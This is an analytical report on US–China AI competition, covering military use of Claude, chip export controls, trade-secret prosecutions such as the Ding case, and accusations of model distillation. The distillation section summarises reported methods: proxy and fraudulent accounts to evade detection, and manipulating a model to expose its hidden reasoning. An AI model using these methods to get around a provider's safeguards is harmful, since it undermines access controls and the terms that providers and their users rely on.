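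The military kept using Claude during the phase-out, including in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing campaign, partly to identify targets (cited by The Intercept). The software involved was reportedly Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Amodei was asked whether Claude had played a part in a strike on the first day of the war that killed about 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he didn't know. His answer is plausible because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. The reports are good evidence that the military used Claude in the campaign, but they do not establish that Claude helped select the school.

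### How companies shape policy on China

American AI companies also try to influence their government's policy on China. The White House invited comments before it wrote the Action Plan and received more than 10,000. OpenAI's submission called DeepSeek "state-controlled", which goes well beyond the public evidence about who funded DeepSeek's early work.

The companies disagree about chip exports. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July 2026 that American frontier models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones on average. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company wants tighter export controls to extend that lead. At the time, Congress was preparing bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

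Anthropic would benefit commercially from such controls. It competes with Chinese developers whose models are often cheaper, and it buys computing power that Chinese companies also want. It would lose few customers to tighter controls, because it sells no chips and has refused to serve companies under Chinese control since September 2025. But Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue when it cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

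Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argues for more sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, and that the United States gains more if those developers depend on American hardware and software. Nvidia also has money at stake, since China brought it about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in the year to January 2025.

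Both arguments may be partly right, because they concern different periods. A shortage of chips can slow Chinese laboratories now, while the lack of American competition gives Chinese chipmakers more customers and more reason to improve. Despite their disagreement, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which uses its chips.

### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
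|---|---|---|
| Money | Government funds invested $184 billion in AI companies, broadly defined, from 2000 to 2023 | Private investors finance most development; the government bought about a tenth of Intel in 2025 |
| Contracts | Police forces were important early customers for facial recognition | Defence and intelligence agencies buy frontier models |
| Data | Chosen companies gained access to police video, medical records and court systems | Companies may receive military test data and briefings, and scientific data through the Genesis Mission |
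| Compulsion | Companies must support intelligence work and provide data for security investigations | Officials can demand customer records, exclude suppliers and threaten to compel production |
| Exit | Companies can seek private capital, but cannot opt out of the intelligence law | Companies can refuse a contract and sue, at the risk of losing other government business |

The US and Chinese governments both give selected companies data and access that competitors lack, and both want civilian AI for their armed forces. The Pentagon's contracts bring company engineers and military planners together, as does China's policy of military-civil fusion, which American officials describe as a danger. By the definition used here, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all been state-backed companies.

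American AI companies depend less on the state for capital than Chinese ones do. Chinese government funds often invested before private ones did, whereas the Pentagon signed its 2025 contracts with companies that had already raised billions of dollars. But the US government has more influence over these companies than its direct payments suggest. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, yet the company told the court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because so many of its customers also work for the military.

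Both governments make secret demands for data. The FBI can use a national security letter to obtain certain customer records and can forbid the company to disclose the request. An American company can ask a judge to set the letter aside, and judges sometimes rule against the government on security matters. Chinese companies have no comparable protection against intelligence requests.

The United States and China differ most clearly in what happens after a company refuses a government demand. Anthropic publicly rejected a demand from the defense secretary, won a ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it, and still had the highest-ranked model on the market in December 2026. There is no well-known case of a Chinese AI company doing anything similar. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that an American trade association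 was worried about the September ruling. If that ruling stands, the Pentagon will find it easier to treat a disagreement over contract terms as a security risk, and the next company may decide that refusing would do it too much harm.

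## Trade-secret prosecutions and the older dispute over technology transfer

American complaints that China acquires technology unfairly are much older than the competition over AI. *Intellectual Property Violations and China* (Hickey and Hart, 2020) traces them back decades and notes that they concern private Chinese companies and citizens as well as the government and its affiliates. The United States has responded to Chinese government policy mainly with tariffs and negotiation, and to theft by individuals with prosecution.

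### The Section 301 dispute

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, to investigate another government's unfair practices and retaliate, usually with tariffs. In March 2018, after a seven-month investigation, the office reported that China pressed foreign companies to give up technology. In some industries a foreign company could operate in China only through a joint venture with a Chinese partner, and it needed licences from officials who had wide discretion to refuse. The office concluded that officials and partners used these requirements to demand technology, often in conversation to avoid leaving a written record.

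The complaint about licensing was easier to prove because China had published the rules. A foreign company that licensed technology to a Chinese customer had to bear the cost if a third party sued over it, and the customer owned any improvements it made. The Trade Representative also accused the Chinese government of directing and financing purchases of American technology companies and of supporting hackers who stole commercial secrets.

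The Chinese government rejected the findings, saying in a September 2018 white paper that foreign companies had shared technology through voluntary contracts and had profited from them. Both accounts can describe the same contract. A carmaker that accepts a joint venture has consented to it and may profit from it, but its alternative was to stay out of the world's largest car market. Few companies complain publicly, for fear of losing business in China, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous surveys. In a 2018 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, about a fifth of companies reported pressure to transfer technology, which suggests that the practice is real but far from universal.

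In March 2019 China repealed the disputed licensing terms and passed a foreign investment law that forbids officials from using administrative means to force technology transfers. By then the United States had put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in September 2020 that the tariffs broke trade rules. The United States appealed to a body that no longer had enough judges to hear the case, so the ruling had no effect.

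China and the United States signed the "Phase One" trade agreement in January 2020. Each promised not to make technology transfer a condition of a joint venture, an acquisition or a licence. China also agreed that once a trade-secret owner offers reasonable evidence of theft in a civil case, the accused company must show that it did not steal the secret. The agreement counted electronic intrusion as trade-secret theft but did not address state-sponsored hacking. It set up no independent tribunal, so a government that thought the other had violated it could only negotiate or retaliate. In May 2024 the U.S. Trade Representative concluded that China had changed some of its practices but kept many others, and the United States raised several of the tariffs.

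These promises matter little for frontier models. The leading American developers do not sell their best models in China, so Chinese officials cannot make a joint venture a condition of market access. The developers are more likely to lose know-how through an employee.

### What prosecutors must prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes, sections 1831 and 1832 of title 18 of the US Code. For either, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret, which means in part that it was valuable because competitors did not know it. They must also show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without permission. The two crimes differ mainly in whom the defendant meant to benefit.

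| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for it |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant must have intended it or known of it | No such requirement |
| Link to trade | The secret must relate to a product or service sold across state or national borders | No such requirement |
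| Maximum penalty for each count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |

Section 1831 treats an organisation as part of a foreign government if that government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. A state-owned Chinese company would qualify, but a private start-up would not qualify just because it is Chinese, and a small government stake would probably not be enough.

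Neither crime requires the thief to have used the secret or passed it on. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that section 1831, the economic espionage statute, applies even if no foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors therefore have to prove what the defendant intended or knew, often without any message from a foreign official. Both crimes concern secret information, and whether copying the answers of a model sold to the public counts as theft is a separate dispute.

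### The case of Linwei Ding

Chhabria made that ruling in the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began taking confidential material in May 2022. He copied it into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. At the trial, prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, and said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

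The documents described Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a chip the company designed for AI, and the machines that hold these chips and the graphics processors Google buys from other companies. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The software designs were probably more useful than the chip specifications, because a company can use them without a chip factory and anyone with a large number of chips has to solve the same problems.

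The Wire China used the trial evidence to reconstruct Ding's career outside Google. Weeks after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800 at the time. Its chairman later asked Ding to tell the staff about Google's internal document library, and asked whether the material was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was once a person had left the job. The law makes roughly the same distinction, but Ding still worked at Google and had copied the documents.

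In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for large groups of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, accepted him and agreed to invest $300,000 for a 7% share. Prosecutors said he got in partly by inventing a reference from a Google vice-president he had never met. That November he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

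Google was slow to notice. Its software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's copying and pasting had removed the labels that its monitoring system looked for. In early December 2023 the company spotted a newer batch of 66 files. Ding told an investigator that he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern in California swiped his badge to make it look as if he was at work. The company discovered the earlier uploads only at the end of the month, after someone outside Google reported the presentation in Beijing. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to China.

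At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the files were personal notes, and prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors replied that their experts thought the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. They also argued that he had uploaded more files when investors asked for more technical detail. The jury took less than three hours to convict him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

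### Why the espionage convictions failed

The FBI called the engineer's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Less than seven months later, on 20 August, Judge Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft counts in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

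There was evidence that Ding had sought business from the Chinese state. In the autumn of 2023 he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and reported that it was willing to invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan. His list of possible customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker. Around December he applied to a talent programme run by a Shanghai district. Such programmes offer pay, research funding or other benefits to people who bring expertise to China from abroad. Ding promised in his application to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

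But the indictment placed the crimes between June 2022 and April 2023, months before any of this. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that at a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting state bodies. The judge answered that they had never told the jury this download was itself a theft.

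In his final ruling, the judge also found that no one had shown that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to an official. By late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes more broadly that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. That is legally correct, but the espionage charges failed partly because of how prosecutors framed this case. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at the trial.

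In other cases, prosecutors have proved a link to the Chinese state. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology, and he later received a 20-year prison sentence. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer who had worked on turbines at General Electric, for conspiring to commit economic espionage (Second Circuit, 2024). Prosecutors accused him of taking support from the Chinese government and arranging research with state institutions.

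Ding was sentenced to one year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The judge had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The prison term is short compared with the 46 months given to Chenguang Gong, who, according to the Justice Department, took more than 3,600 files from a Californian company, including designs for sensors that detect missile launches. Ding's sentence is closer to the 18 months given in 2020 to Anthony Levandowski, an American engineer who took self-driving car files from Google before joining Uber. Levandowski received a presidential pardon before serving any of his sentence.

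The State Department then imposed sanctions, which need no trial, on Zhisuan and four MiraclePlus entities on 19 October 2026 under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in them. The department had first used the law in February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The case against MiraclePlus looks weaker than the one against Zhisuan, because prosecutors had said Ding deceived MiraclePlus, among others. But the law also covers those who benefit from a theft, and MiraclePlus had acquired a share in Zhisuan. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned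 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The China Initiative

Ding's prosecutors stressed that wanting to help China succeed is not a crime. They had reason to be careful, because the Justice Department had recently abandoned the China Initiative, a programme that many scientists believed had treated that wish as a crime. Attorney General Jeff Sessions started the initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage, hacking and trade-secret theft. The department said at the time that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade-secret cases had some connection to China.

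The department never published a full list of the cases or defined what belonged in the programme. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) built their own database for the MIT Technology Review article *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, about a quarter of whom had been convicted by then. Many of the others were in China, where American courts could not try them. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned "research integrity", usually a scientist's failure to declare a Chinese post or grant.

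The cases against researchers went badly for prosecutors. In July 2021 they dropped charges against five visiting Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties, and in January 2022 they dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee, was tried on charges of hiding his work for a Beijing university from NASA, which may not fund joint projects with China. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every charge, as recorded in LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). Hu had lost his job by then, but the university later rehired him.

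Hu's case differed from Ding's in the conduct as much as the result. Google's logs showed Ding copying confidential files, and his theft convictions stood. Prosecutors never charged Hu with theft. They tried to treat incomplete paperwork as fraud, although NASA had received the research it paid for.

The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that a review had found no racial bias in the cases, but that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias. But Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, studied cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015 and found that about a fifth of the defendants of Asian descent were never proved guilty of a serious crime, roughly twice the rate for others. This suggests that prosecutors charged Asian defendants on weaker evidence, though it does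 not establish their motives. Chhabria expressed a similar doubt about Ding's case in April 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

### Deterrence and its cost

Supporters of prosecution argue that the threat of prison makes engineers less likely to steal trade secrets, and that companies invest more in research when the law protects the results. No one can measure how many thefts the threat prevents, because no one knows how many succeed. The share of prosecutions that involve China does not show this either, since it depends partly on where investigators look.

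Ding's case gives little reason to think that prosecution deters theft. He began copying three months after the China Initiative ended, following years of publicity about cases like his. He understood the danger, telling a colleague in the autumn of 2023, "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." He went back anyway and came within a day of leaving for good. Prosecution mainly threatens people who intend to stay in the United States or return there. A sentence of less than a year is also a modest deterrent for someone who hopes to found a valuable company, though Ding lost his career at Google and may lose his right to live in the United States.

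Critics argue that broad investigations drive away researchers the United States needs. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 American researchers of Chinese descent and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. Considering leaving is a weak measure of actual departures, and people who felt threatened may have been more willing to respond. But the study also used the addresses listed in scientists' papers to track their moves. Departures from the United States rose by about 75% after the China Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

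The initiative cannot account for the whole increase. The pandemic, stricter visa rules and better-paid posts at Chinese universities came in the same years. The survey also covered academics in many fields, and AI researchers may have behaved differently. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did.

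Established AI researchers have not left en masse, but the United States has a lot to lose if they start to. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Neither count includes students who decided not to come. The Chinese government also worries about losing people and know-how, and limits foreign travel by some AI staff.

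The research-integrity cases caused most of the harm to talent that these figures suggest, and they did little to protect trade secrets. Prosecutors can drop such cases and still charge people who copy confidential files. Companies can also monitor their own systems more closely. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads for almost a year before anyone looked at them, so better monitoring would probably have stopped him sooner than the threat of a longer sentence would.

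## Accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

American companies say that Chinese laboratories have distilled their models, which means training a model on another model's answers. They say the laboratories have collected these answers on an industrial scale, using false accounts and breaking the companies' terms of service. Distillation requires only the answers, not secret files like those Linwei Ding copied from Google. The Chinese government calls the accusations baseless, and it is unclear which law, if any, the practice breaks.

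### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In distillation, engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A developer who can see all the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them, by minimising

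L₁ = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) log q(v | cₜ)

Here cₜ is the prompt plus the text before position *t*, p(v | cₜ) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, and q(v | cₜ) is the student's. The loss L₁ is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

A developer who has only the teacher's text minimises

L₂ = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

where yₜ is the token that the teacher wrote. This is the ordinary way to train a language model on any text.

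SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns one word a 90% chance and another 8%. The first method gives the student both figures at once, while the second gives it only the word the teacher picked, so the student needs many samples to estimate how likely the other word was. L₂ equals L₁ when averaged over the teacher's possible answers, so the student can learn the same thing from enough text, but less efficiently.

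SiliconANGLE says Moonshot is accused of using the first method, but that method does not work through a commercial interface, so the accusations concern training on text. Companies sell only the finished text or, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens out of a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. The two models would also need the same vocabulary, or some way to translate between them.

The most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because it contains the method as well as the result, and developers try to hide it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, customers who connect their software to Claude receive this reasoning only in encrypted form, so a distiller has to manipulate the model into writing it out. A teacher model can also grade the student model's own attempts or write new tasks for it to practise on. Both methods use little of the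 teacher's text but can improve the student considerably.

### What 16 million exchanges can teach

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company said that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It did not give their length. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the total would be

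16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The answers would make up about 0.2% of that amount, or about 2% if they were ten times as long. They could not replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns language and most of its general knowledge. The student's developer still has to collect the text for that stage and find the chips to train on it.

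The later stages need much less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, on about 800,000 examples. Sixteen million is twenty times as many, which is plenty for teaching a capable model to plan a long programming task or recover from a mistake. Even at the $50 per million output tokens that Fortune (2026) reports for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive public model, 32 billion tokens would cost only $1.6 million.

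The three laboratories' shares of the total differed widely. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. On the same assumption, DeepSeek collected 300 million tokens, a small amount even for fine-tuning.

### The first accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but did not publish that evidence. When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which can include text written by other companies' models. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve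 R1. Most models use external data, and DeepSeek's description does not show that the data came from OpenAI.

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

Anthropic's accusation that month was the first to include detailed figures. The company does not sell Claude in China, and it said the three laboratories had accessed the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many run by resellers. It identified the laboratories from network addresses, account data and reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours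 of its release.

These details make the accusation more credible than OpenAI's first one, but Anthropic released no logs that outsiders could check. Anthropic also had a policy aim, since the same post argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips. None of the three laboratories had responded when TechInformed reported the story.

The White House joined the accusations on 23 April with a memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes Kratsios as writing that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". The memo referred to government information without publishing it, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI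 secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was due in Beijing the following month to seek economic concessions.

Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers. Lawfare reported that the letter described 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models. Quartz (2026) reported that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable.

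Moonshot's defenders replied that there had not been enough time to copy Fable 5, which had gone on general sale on 1 July. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the American company Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch that no one could collect so much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

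But some people had used Fable 5 before July. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's apology to its users about the model's safeguards on 11 June, nearly three weeks before the company settled its dispute with the Trump administration over access. Moonshot may therefore have had some access to Fable about five weeks before it released K3. Five weeks is far too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, so it is very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable. But that could be enough time to add some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training.

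Anthropic later reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought Kimi was answering them. According to the report, Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. The vast majority of the requests went to Claude Opus, a less powerful model than Fable. Anthropic is the only source for this fairly detailed account of Moonshot training on Claude's answers, and the more specific claim that Fable contributed to K3 rests on the government's word.

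### The September disclosures

On 8 September the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been extracting answers from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed 18 models that Moonshot had allegedly used. The agencies described the methods but did not publish the records behind these findings.

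Parts of the advisory do not fit together well. The agencies called the $5.6 million figure that DeepSeek published in December 2024 for training V3 misleading, because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Yet SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that most of the models the agencies said DeepSeek had distilled, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out in 2025. Those models could have helped with later versions of V3 and R1, but only the GPT-4 models on the list were old enough to have helped with the originals. The figure does understate what V3 cost because, as DeepSeek itself said, it covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research.

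The advisory is also not wholly independent of the companies' claims. It repeats Anthropic's claim from February that MiniMax switched models within 24 hours. The agencies probably had other sources, since the advisory also names StepFun, which Anthropic had not publicly accused.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state involvement in the advisory. The companies that the public knows most about have an obvious commercial motive, which is enough to explain what they allegedly did without a government order.

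Anthropic's September report named seven laboratories. Five of them are also on the government's list, and the others are Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic counted over different periods, so the daily averages in the last column are easier to compare than the totals.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
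| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | No count | | |
| SenseTime | No count | | |

The number of exchanges does not equal the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer paying customers. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant while developing its own models. The other two laboratories obtained Claude's answers less directly. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax secretly owned a reselling service that offered only American models.

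According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also forwarded its customers' requests to Claude. These included work on a case management system for a Chinese police force and data from a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry. If Anthropic is right, those harmed included Chinese companies and officials whose confidential data went to an American company without their knowledge.

Some evidence comes from Chinese sources. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models to train their own in increasingly sophisticated ways. The review supports the general claim better than another statement from Washington would, because the people doing the work wrote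 many of the documents. The review does not confirm Anthropic's counts or the use of fraudulent accounts.

### China's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), issued on 27 July, was the government's first direct response on Kimi K3. The ministry said that the American accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that the models had been released too close together for copying to have taken place. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, which translated the statement, noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while defending distillation as common in both countries. These positions are compatible, but the defence would matter less if the ministry were sure of its denial. None of the six companies in the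 September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

The ministry was right that American companies use Chinese models in this way. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, had used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to download and build on, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude. Anthropic and Kratsios have both called distillation itself legitimate, and the American companies object to the deception and the lack of permission.

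The charge of hypocrisy is harder to answer when it comes from writers and artists. American laboratories trained their models on huge amounts of other people's work without permission, and many of the owners have sued. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but could not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If training on a copyrighted book can be fair use, it is difficult to argue that training on a model's answer is wrong in itself. In both disputes, the stronger complaint is about how a company obtained the material.

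### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says the rapid progress of the accused laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In its own experiments, distillation significantly improved models with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. Anthropic has not published those experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them. The three American agencies went further and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

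Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and more of their training consists of attempting tasks. He argued that if copying answers were enough, anyone could catch up with GLM or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, which no one has managed. This reasoning is good when applied to older open-weight models, because competitors can download them and train on their full output probabilities, which is more efficient than training on answers alone. It was weaker for K3, which had been out for only about a week when he made the argument.

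Even as training shifts towards practice, developers still use a teacher model. Zhipu used Claude to judge its models' answers, and Alibaba used it to help build the simulated environments in which its models practise. Lambert himself wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Claude had become more valuable as a teacher because it was unusually good at long tasks.

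Distillation has probably helped Chinese laboratories narrow the gap in programming and other long tasks, but they probably had to build strong models of their own first. How many months distillation saved them is unknown.

### What American law forbids

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, has called unauthorised distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". American courts have not established that it is either. Four areas of law might apply, but each has a gap.

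The most direct claim is breach of contract, because the American companies' terms prohibit customers from using the answers to build competing models. But a laboratory that buys access or transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to those terms. Collecting damages would also be difficult, since Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. Copyright law can override a contract claim as well. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's case against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data, partly for that reason.

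Copyright gives the laboratories little help. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025 that American copyright requires a human author, so an answer written entirely by a model has no copyright to infringe. Several of the experts Shen quoted made this point about Kimi K3.

Trade-secret law allows people to buy a product and work out how it was made. Answers sold to the public are not secret, but the hidden reasoning behind them might be, because Anthropic encrypts it and tries to stop customers from extracting it. The law also treats deception as an improper way to obtain a secret. In a 2020 case about insurance quotes, another federal appeals court held that copying a database in bulk could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A laboratory could similarly argue that millions of answers together reveal something that one answer does not.

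The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the Act does not cover people who misuse information they are allowed to access, so breaking a website's terms probably does not violate it. Using a stolen password or access key is much more clearly illegal, and paying with a stolen credit card is fraud under older laws. Anthropic says resellers have done both. To convict someone at a laboratory, prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew what the resellers were doing.

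### Sanctions, identity checks and shared warnings

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese developers if it found proof of copying. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supported adding the laboratories to the Entity List and passing the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and argued that a longer American lead would leave more time to make models safe. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the list for distillation. China has promised to respond to any measure that substantially harms its interests.

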